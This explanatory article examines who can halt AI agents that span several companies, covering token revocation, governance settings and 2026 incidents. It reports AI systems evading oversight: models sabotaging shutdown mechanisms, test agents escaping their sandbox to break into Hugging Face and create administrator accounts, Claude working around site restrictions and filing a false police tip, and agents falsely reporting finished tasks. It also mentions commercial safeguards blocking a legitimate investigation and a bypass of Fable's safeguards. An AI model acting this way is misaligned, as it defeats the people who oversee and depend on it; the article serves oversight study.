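# Who holds the off switch when AI agents from many companies share one environment

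## What does it take to stop an agent that depends on several companies?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to a program that uses tools and accounts to carry out the model's instructions over many steps, with little supervision. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and some have begun to let them negotiate and buy. A single agent often depends on several companies. One trains the model, another deploys the agent, and a third runs the website or marketplace where it acts. If the agent starts to do harm, each company can switch off part of what the agent depends on, but the law professor Oren Perez concludes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that none of them can stop the whole system.

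Stopping an agent requires stop capacity (the technical ability to halt the agent or something it depends on) and stop authority (the legal or contractual right to order or carry out a halt). Different parties may hold them. A regulator may be entitled to order a halt it cannot carry out, and a cloud company that could carry it out may have no clear right to do so. Any argument about who should have stop authority therefore depends on who can halt which components and what would keep running after each halt.

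### The parts of an agent and the parties around it

An agent's program runs a loop. It sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the results so far. The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it. The program calls the tool and sends the result back to the model, and this repeats until the model's output or a rule in the program ends the task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices by engineers from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, describes agents this way.

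A tool is anything outside the program that the agent can call, such as a mail service, a database or a shop's ordering system. Most tools require a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets an agent use an account. The program holds the credentials. Kasselman and colleagues say the model should never have them, because malicious text could manipulate it into disclosing them. The program and the model usually run on servers that belong to different firms.

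This division of labour makes an agent easier to stop. A model asked to send an email produces only a request, and no email is sent until the program, which holds the mail account, acts on it. The program is conventional software, as Perez points out, and closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever text the model produces.

Asking the agent to stop is much less dependable. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, if a program lets the model run any command on the program's server, the model can tamper with a switch there, so the switch has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

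The model provider trains the model and usually runs it on servers that others send requests to. The deployer is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and accounts. The platform operator runs the shared environment in which agents of several deployers act. An affected third party is someone who is harmed by the agent's actions but has no contract with its deployer or provider. Public authorities, such as regulators and courts, can sometimes order the others to act but normally don't run any of the systems themselves. Companies further up the supply chain rent out servers, make chips or supply electricity. One firm can fill several of these roles, as when a model provider also sells finished agents.

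### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez lists six places where someone can stop a running agent: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. The list is rough, and its order is not a shutdown sequence.

The model provider controls the model's output and, usually, the servers that run it. It can stop the output, for instance by refusing requests from one account. The program then receives no new instructions, but it may still carry out those it already has. The provider can also stop the servers from answering anyone. The program and any tool calls under way still continue, and every other customer loses the model as well. In June 2026, after a US government order aimed at foreign nationals, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because it could not sort users by nationality.

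The deployer typically controls the interfaces through which the program acts on tools and services. It can cut off one and leave the others, so an agent can lose its payment account and keep its calendar. But the program may retry, switch to another tool or send the task by another route. The company that runs a service can also refuse the agent's requests, which is mostly how a platform operator can stop an agent.

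The deployer or a cloud company controls the program's server. Shutting the server down ends the loop on that machine, but someone can still start the program again elsewhere, and other companies' systems will finish processing any calls that have already reached them.

Chips and electricity are further from the agent, so halting them is a cruder way to stop it. Perez assigns control of the chips to their maker or to a regulator. Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but not what a chip does once it is running. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing an authorisation. Because many customers can share the same hardware, halting it would probably stop much more than the faulty agent. The utility or the data centre can cut the power, but that stops only the equipment on that supply and may corrupt the logs that investigators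 need.

There may be more than six places where someone could intervene. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI communicated through a shared store of software components, and Perez treats such a channel as another place to intervene.

Stopping the agent at any of these sites does not undo what it has already done in other systems. Its messages, orders, payments and changes to calendars, databases and other records all remain, and any action already queued in another company's system will still run on schedule. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a separate risk in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, its deployer cannot reverse the commitment alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or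 the courts, all of which work at human speed or slower.

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. If it stops between taking a customer's payment and placing the order, the customer is worse off than if it had stopped a minute earlier or later. A good stop brings the system to a safe state, where it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerous half done. Whether an agent reaches a safe state depends on which sites people stop and what they preserve at each step.

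### Halting, quarantining, limiting and revoking

Halting an agent stops it from acting, temporarily or permanently. Quarantine cuts the agent off from other systems but preserves the agent, its records and its state, so that investigators can find out what went wrong and the deployer can resume the work if nothing did. A rate limit leaves the agent running but caps how much it may do in a given time. It suits cases where the volume of actions is the danger, or where there is not yet enough evidence to justify a halt. For resources that many agents share, Reid and colleagues suggest automatic responses ranging from a rate limit to a pause of the whole system, with thresholds that the operator keeps secret so that agents do not game them.

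Revocation means withdrawing a credential so that services no longer accept it. It doesn't stop the agent itself, which may keep running and making requests, but it has the advantage of not needing the agent's cooperation.

All of these measures require checking who is giving the order. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. If anyone who appears to have authority can use a stop channel, an attacker can use it against the agent. The check therefore has to happen outside the agent, which should not be able to decide whether to follow a valid order.

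### Why a withdrawn token can keep working

Revoking an agent's access often does not take effect immediately. Typically, a user or company approves the agent's access to a service, and an authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The agent presents the token with each request. The service must then check whether the token is valid, and the July draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, allows two ways to do this.

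With one kind of token, the service checks with the authorisation server that the token is still active, so the next request fails once someone has withdrawn it. With the other kind, the service checks only the issuer's signature and the expiry time, both of which are in the token. This is quicker and puts less load on the issuer, but withdrawing the token doesn't change either of them. If the server issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and the deployer withdraws it at 10:05, the service will accept it for another 55 minutes unless it learns of the withdrawal some other way. A service that checks with the server but stores the answer may also accept a withdrawn token, though usually for a shorter time, until the stored answer expires.

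One remedy is to issue tokens that last only minutes and renew them automatically. The issuer can then revoke an agent's access by refusing the next renewal, which is partly why Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials. However, a failure at the issuer would soon stop every agent that needs a renewal. Fixed keys with no link to a particular agent tend to last a long time and are hard to replace, and Kasselman and colleagues consider them unsuitable for agents. If several agents share one key, withdrawing it stops all of them.

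Sub-agents add a further delay. An agent can start other agents and give them parts of its task, and each is a separate program, possibly with its own token. If the deployer stops the parent and nothing passes the stop on, the sub-agents continue "invisibly and ungoverned", as Reid and colleagues put it. They propose that a parent shut down its sub-agents whenever it shuts down, that every agent have a limit on how long it can run, and that platforms cap how many sub-agents can run at once. The time limit seems the most robust, because a parent that has crashed or lost power cannot pass on a stop. They also warn against checking permissions only at the start of a long task, because withdrawing permission partway through has to interrupt agents already at work.

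### Telling another company that access has ended

The delay between withdrawing an agent's approval and ending its access grows when the agent works across companies. An agent that moves from one firm's systems to another's can exchange its token for a signed grant, then present the grant to the second firm's authorisation server and receive a new token with its own expiry time. If the first firm withdraws its approval, the second won't know unless somebody tells it. IT Brief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that sessions in systems of this kind could stay exposed for days or weeks after a user's role or the threat had changed.

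The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body for digital identity, made the main attempt to close the gap when it approved three specifications in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework carries security messages between systems. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages about changes to a session, including one for "session revoked". *OpenID CAEP 1.0* applies to "human or robotic users", which could include agents. The third specification covers security problems with whole accounts.

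A company that withdraws an agent's access sends a "session revoked" signal to every company that has subscribed to its signals. The recipient matches the signal to an agent it knows, then ends the session, discards stored tokens or reduces what the agent may do. The sender cannot do this on the recipient's behalf. Under the IETF draft, participants "may" subscribe, and recipients "should" cut back access after a relevant signal. They "must" enforce a revocation "without undue delay", but the draft doesn't specify how many seconds that allows. The signal therefore has no effect at a company that never subscribed, and little effect at one that cannot tell which agent it concerns.

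Adoption of the standards is under way but incomplete. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Why CAEP matters now*, names Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters, though this comes from an executive of a company that had adopted the standards. Companies also need to implement the standards in compatible ways, and the profile meant to ensure that is not yet final. A final review began in July 2026, but the group's chairs found in September that the text needed changes, and the group decided to revise it and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). The same group is extending its standards toward agents, Olivier writes for the foundation. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told the US standards agency NIST that "weak revocation paths" were among the failures behind many of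 the risks from agents.

Standards for agent identity are at an earlier stage. An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version, which is official work in progress but not yet a standard. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic engineer, would give each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns, on platforms that host many agents for each customer. A company needs something like this to revoke one faulty agent without affecting the customer's other agents.

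### Three kinds of setting

How many of these switches one party can use depends on where the agent works. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of setting by the minimum governance that any two agents there share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules, as when a company uses its own agents to sort and answer its IT requests. The company may rent the model from a provider, but it can stop all the agents without asking anyone.

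Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, which they negotiate themselves or a platform operator sets. Each organisation can halt its own agents. The rules can also provide for common identities, rate limits and suspension, and stopping agents across the group works only as well as those provisions.

In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure that no central body governs. Some participants may follow voluntary standards, but otherwise each organisation can only contain its own agents and refuse contact with others.

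Companies can misjudge whether they govern the whole system. A company that builds a service agent for human customers may think it does, but once a customer sends their own agent, the company controls only one of the two agents in the conversation.

Deliberate links between organisations' agents were still uncommon in mid-2026. In their talks with industry, Reid and colleagues found mostly internal productivity agents and customer-facing agents with narrow limits. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. It would take only a small change to create a market with agents on both sides.

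### A faulty order stream in a marketplace

Suppose a café chain deploys an agent to order paper cups for its branches. The agent runs on one company's model and buys through an online marketplace. It has started a helper agent for each city, and each helper has its own token. A packaging seller on the same marketplace has deployed a sales agent that runs on another company's model. The seller keeps no stock, so its agent passes each sale to a wholesaler, whose ordinary ordering software books production at a small cup maker. The cup maker has a contract only with the wholesaler.

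One morning the seller's agent begins to answer orders with the status "accepted". The café chain's program is waiting for "confirmed", so it treats the order as failed and places it again, requesting 40 cartons every two minutes. Reid and colleagues describe this type of fault, in which two organisations' agents use the same fields but interpret them differently. Each agent does what its owner set it up to do, and each order looks normal. To fill the orders, the cup maker buys board, starts printing the chain's logo and turns other customers away.

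| Party | What it can switch off | What it cannot switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Café chain | Its agent, the helpers it knows about, and their tokens | The seller's agent; orders already placed |
| Packaging seller | Its own agent and the flow of orders to the wholesaler | The chain's agents, which may turn to other sellers |
| Provider of the chain's model | The chain's access to that model | Orders already placed; a program that can switch to another model |
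| Provider of the seller's model | The seller's access to that model | The chain's agents; orders already with the wholesaler |
| Marketplace operator | Either firm's account, or all trade in cups | Orders already with the wholesaler; purchases on other sites |
| Wholesaler | Its bookings with the cup maker | Either firm's agents |
| Cup maker | Its own order intake and machines | Anything outside its own business |
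| Public authority | Nothing directly, though it may be able to order others to act | Anything for which it has no legal power |

Withdrawing an agent's token may not stop it immediately. Suppose the chain notices the problem at 10:05 and withdraws a token that is valid until 11:00, but leaves the program running. If the marketplace checks tokens without contacting the issuer, 27 more orders will go through, for a total of 1,080 cartons. Shutting down the main agent's program would be faster, but any helper with the same fault would continue under its own token. The marketplace could block the chain's account at once, but this would also stop the chain's other purchases that morning.

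A halt in the wrong place can make things worse. If the provider of the seller's model cuts off access first, the seller's agent stops replying. The chain's program gets no answer and keeps retrying, so orders collect in the marketplace's queue. When access is restored, the seller's agent sends those orders on to the wholesaler.

The cup maker probably notices the harm first but knows the least about its cause. It sees a series of bookings from a wholesaler it trusts, and nothing in them shows that an agent is involved. It can stop its machines, but it risks breaking its contract if the orders are real. Because the cup maker does not know that the marketplace is involved, it cannot ask the marketplace to suspend an account.

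An effective stop would require at least three firms to act. The marketplace would pause the chain's account, the chain would shut down its agent and every helper, and the wholesaler would cancel the bookings the cup maker had not yet begun. Perez found no law that requires firms in this position to cooperate, so the stop would depend on their contracts and on whether somebody at each firm answered the phone.

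## Who has stopped AI agents so far, and what happened?

Four episodes from 2026 give some idea of how stopping agents works in practice. A company stopped an intrusion by another company's agents, a government had two models withdrawn, a developer reported months late what its agent had done on a police website, and a stranger got an agent to shut itself down. None was as complicated as the café chain's orders. In the first and third, the same company made the model and ran the agents, which should have made stopping them easier.

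### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, without the safeguards in its public products, could find and exploit security flaws. The agents left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that would help them with the tests. Perez, citing an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, says that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that 700 of them joined the attack.

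Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It uses language models to separate real threats from routine security alerts, and this system connected several signals that together suggested a break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the credentials the agents had taken. According to a later, fuller timeline summarised in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut them off on July 13, after about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

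Hugging Face could act only on its own systems. It didn't know whose agents these were or which model they ran on, so it couldn't contact the deployer or the model's provider. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published what it knew on July 16. As Perez notes, a private firm's own defences stopped the agents, and the firm did not rely on any law about AI to do so.

Other companies' safety measures also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 actions and work out what the agents had done. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. So a model provider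 that blocks dangerous-looking requests may also block people trying to stop an agent.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at the source, and it had been getting warnings since May. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow |
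| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents under test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents overload an internal store of software. OpenAI takes it offline, preserves its contents and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off |
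| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert points to agents at work inside OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
| July 23–25 | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible, then ends all training and use of the main one |
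| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version of the model still running and shuts it down |

OpenAI had trained the models, deployed the agents and set up the environment they ran in. Nothing in its account suggests that it lacked the right or the means to halt them on June 27. The on-call staff had the evidence but judged a halt unnecessary. By then the agents had already taken over the internal software store, so this was a missed stop, a failure to halt agents that were doing serious harm. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

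OpenAI responded better on July 5, when it took the store offline, kept the evidence and withdrew the credentials, which is close to a standard quarantine. It restarted the tests two days later, after fixing the flaws it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been cooperating. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board. A restart condition is what someone must show, and to whom, before a halted system may run again. If OpenAI had required an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a software repair, the tests would probably have stayed off for longer, and Hugging Face might have been spared.

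OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days, and they found the connection only by sharing it. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. While investigating, it had also seen one of OpenAI's server addresses and an account at a third company where OpenAI had found the agents' files. OpenAI told the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It was then unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

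Hugging Face's stop had protected only Hugging Face. Six days later, agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into OpenAI's systems, and one group regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Besides ending the tests, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, which they did in the first hours of July 20. The agents' files at the third company needed a separate process so that investigators could keep copies before anyone deleted the originals. The main halt also missed a version of the model, which ran until July 29. Since a company can overlook a running copy of its own model for nine days, an outsider who orders it to stop everything cannot assume that everything has stopped.

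### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's intervention in June 2026 was much faster and rested on weaker evidence. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

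Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon called government officials about the supposed problem on the evening of June 11, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called as well. Officials spent hours the next morning trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

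Anthropic did not meet that deadline. The government had spent most of the day making requests before it issued a formal directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality as people used the models, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived.

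It could not have carried out the halt itself, because Anthropic held the switch, and that switch stopped more than the order required. Any agent running on Fable that evening lost its model, even in the middle of a task. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a program that could change models might have kept running.

Anthropic complied but objected to the reason. It understood that the government was concerned about a method of getting Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the method had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if a narrow bypass like this were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The directive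 was never published, and Perez says that its legal basis remains unstated.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access when it first heard of it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion to what the report contained. She believed the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

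The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal. During those 19 days, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

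Anthropic also gave other models the tests from Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. On this evidence the withdrawal looks like a false stop, a halt of a system that was doing no serious harm. But nearly all the public evidence comes from the company hurt by the halt, and the government has not published its own. Without a record of what the officials knew on June 12, outsiders cannot tell whether they overreacted or were right to be cautious for two weeks.

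The models' return has had less attention than their withdrawal, but Perez considers it instructive because it happened in stages and depended on evidence. No rule required this, and the two sides worked out the conditions while the models were off. Anthropic has since asked for common standards, because governments have no agreed measure of when a bypass is serious enough to act on. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

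### Claude on other people's websites

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed an intrusion within days, but smaller harms can go unnoticed by everyone. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form there and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases.

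Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They searched the site's records and found the tip labelled as spam. It had never reached an investigator. The spam label was the only effective stop in the episode, and it probably had nothing to do with anyone recognising an agent. Anthropic's warning came 81 days after the tip. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives could have spent that time on it and perhaps questioned someone.

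The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

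Anthropic says most of these cases were forms of what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot finish a task. OpenAI likewise says it had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent. This matters especially to platform operators, because a persistent model may try to get around a refusal.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by changing how it trains its models and cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This halted a whole class of tests, long after the behaviour that prompted it. Anthropic could do this without asking anyone because it was both the model provider and the deployer. The website owners could not halt the tests. They could have blocked an agent they recognised, but a single form from an unknown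 visitor gives them very little to identify it by.

Anthropic had already learned how hard it is to find such behaviour afterwards. It reported on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during security tests built by an evaluation partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did). That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as serious as these four.

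A search on that scale offers some reassurance that the company has missed little, if Claude can be trusted to review Claude's transcripts. But it shows what happened only afterward, when there is usually nothing left to stop. Only Anthropic had the transcripts, so the owners of the affected systems depended on the company to search them and report what it found.

### An agent that obeyed a copied name

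The problem so far has been stopping agents too late or on thin evidence, but an agent may also stop for someone who has no right to stop it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this, among other things, in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents on two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and gave each agent its own machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

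Perez's case of the copied display name comes from this study. The agent noticed the deception in the channel where it already knew its owner. The researcher posing as the owner then opened a new private channel under the same name, and there the agent went along with the instructions. The paper is slightly inconsistent about how far the shutdown got. According to the case summary, the agent complied, but a figure caption describes it as preparing to comply.

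The real owner could control the machine through a secure web page that required a token. The stranger didn't need that page, because the agent took orders in a chat and could run commands on its own machine and edit its own instructions. This left the agent to decide who its owner was. Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. A platform could help by showing agents a fixed account number beside the name, but keeping shutdown orders out of the chat altogether would be safer.

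An agent's statement that it has stopped, or has stopped the right thing, is poor evidence, so someone has to check the machine. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not. In another case, someone had asked an agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program. It could then no longer use email, and nobody had made sure that the secret was gone.

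The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one successful trick is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so the study does not measure how often agents fall for a copied name. Its agents also had broader powers than a careful company would normally grant, including unrestricted use of the command line.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Four episodes are a small sample, and they became well known partly because they were unusual. Perez tried to find out what normally happens, using about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Two language models from different companies independently classified each case, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. In about 970 of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis (about 80%), nobody stopped the system.

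Perez then asked what was missing in the cases where a stop was possible but did not happen. In 506 cases it was authority: no one had a clear legal or institutional right to stop the system. In 126 it was technology, so "possible" must include stops that someone could have built beforehand. The four-to-one majority for authority reflects the kinds of harm in the database. The missing element was mostly authority when AI had spread false information or done economic or social damage, and mostly technology when the harm was physical. For example, a website can usually take down a fake video, and the question is who has the right to insist on it.

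For agentic systems, which act with some independence, the split reverses, with authority missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Only 6 of those 30 cases involved software agents of the kind discussed here, too few to support a general claim about such agents. The other 24 involved other kinds of system, which are stopped in other ways. The split is therefore not enough to conclude that agents mainly need better off switches and that the question of who may use them can wait.

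The study's database depends on what people notice and report. A stop that works early enough leaves little harm to report, so the true share of harmful systems that someone stops is probably higher than one in five. The two models also had to judge from written accounts whether a stop that never happened would have been possible. Using models from different companies guards against the quirks of either one, but not against assumptions they share, for example about how easily a firm can shut down a service. The cases in the database mostly predate the spread of agents that work across several companies, so they provide little evidence about stops that need several firms to act.

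The split between authority and technology also does not obviously account for what went wrong at OpenAI on June 27. The company had both the authority and the technology to stop the agents, but its staff saw the alert, identified the agents that had caused it and let them continue. Perez treats the evidence that justifies a stop as a separate part of the problem, but the count of missing stops does not measure that part. A new legal power or a better switch would have done less to prevent the OpenAI failure than any other in these four episodes.

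## Should the deployer, the model provider or the platform hold the switch?

OpenAI was the deployer, the model provider and the operator of the test environment when its staff let the agents keep running on June 27. On a marketplace, different companies usually hold these roles, and each has a reasonable claim to the switch. To halt the café chain's repeated cup orders, each company would stop something different.

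### The deployer

The deployer knows what the agent is for. The café chain knows how many cups its branches use, so anyone there who sees a second order for 40 cartons two minutes after the first will recognize it as a mistake, while to everyone else it looks like an ordinary purchase. The chain also holds the agent's credentials and has a reason to act quickly, because it has to pay for the surplus.

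The chain is also best able to shut the agent down in the right order. Perez distinguishes a simple stop, such as the red button beside an escalator, from the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. Stopping an ordering agent is more like shutting down the plant. The chain should first stop new orders, then use the agent's account to find and cancel the unwanted ones, and only then withdraw the tokens. If it withdraws the tokens first, it loses its quickest way to cancel orders. An outsider would not know which orders the branches still need.

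But the chain sees only its own side of the trade, so it can't tell that the seller's agent is also answering "accepted" to other customers, or that a wholesaler is passing the orders on. After the chain shuts down its agent, the same fault could continue with any other buyer whose program waits for "confirmed".

The packaging seller is also a deployer, but it has less reason to stop its agent because each duplicate order looks like another sale. As long as it expects to be paid, it gains by leaving the agent running, while the cup maker turns other customers away.

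Some deployers are absent or impossible to find. A small firm might leave an agent running unwatched over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were in its systems. If only the deployer had the right to halt an agent, nobody could lawfully halt one whose deployer was unknown.

### The model provider

Suppose the fault lay in the model instead. The provider releases an update, and the new version starts to treat "accepted" as a refusal. Agents that run on it begin to reorder printer paper and cleaning supplies as well as cups, all on the same morning. Hundreds of deployers would each have to find the cause, and many would start by searching their own software. Only the provider could restore the previous version for all of them at once.

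Short of withdrawing a model, a provider can refuse one customer's requests or redirect requests on certain subjects. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it redirected requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Redirecting by subject would not help much with the cups, because a request to buy them reads the same whether or not anybody needs them. The provider would have to cut off the customer or withdraw the model, and the Fable withdrawal showed how many others the latter affects.

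In the original example, the provider's switch might not work at all, because the chain's program may be able to resend a failed order without the model.

A provider deciding whether to halt a model is judging its own product. Withdrawing the model costs it income and amounts to admitting that something is wrong. OpenAI was wrong to let its agents keep running in June, and Anthropic may well have been right to object to the Fable withdrawal, but in both cases outsiders have had to rely largely on the company's own evidence.

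Providers have no off switch for some models. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy on their own servers. Hugging Face benefited from this when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, but an attacker could use such a model just as freely. A system that relied on providers to halt agents would therefore work worst against the deployers most determined to keep theirs running.

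### The platform operator

The marketplace can see both sides of the misunderstanding because its records show an order for 40 cartons every two minutes and the reply "accepted" each time. It can shut out either agent without help from the deployer or the model provider, whichever company's model the agent runs on. It could also hold back the duplicate orders and let the chain's other purchases through, if its software allows that.

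The platform can't control what agents do elsewhere, such as the wholesaler's bookings or the chain's purchases on other sites. A marketplace that takes a commission also earns money from each duplicate order, so it may be slow to question them.

The more serious worry is that an operator may shut out a competitor's agents and give safety as the reason. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity has become the main test of how far a platform may go in shutting out agents. It produced the first federal appeals court decision on how the main US anti-hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

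### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop when asked (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). Perplexity told the courts that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

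Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. It had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have given that party their passwords. A company that continues after receiving a letter telling it to stop is accessing the system without authorisation. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

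On March 9, 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The court found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and set it aside on August 4.

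The August decision depended on how the Assistant works. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the court read the federal law as covering a person who enters a computer system. Because the Assistant is a tool, not a person, and Perplexity's servers never entered Amazon's, the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook.

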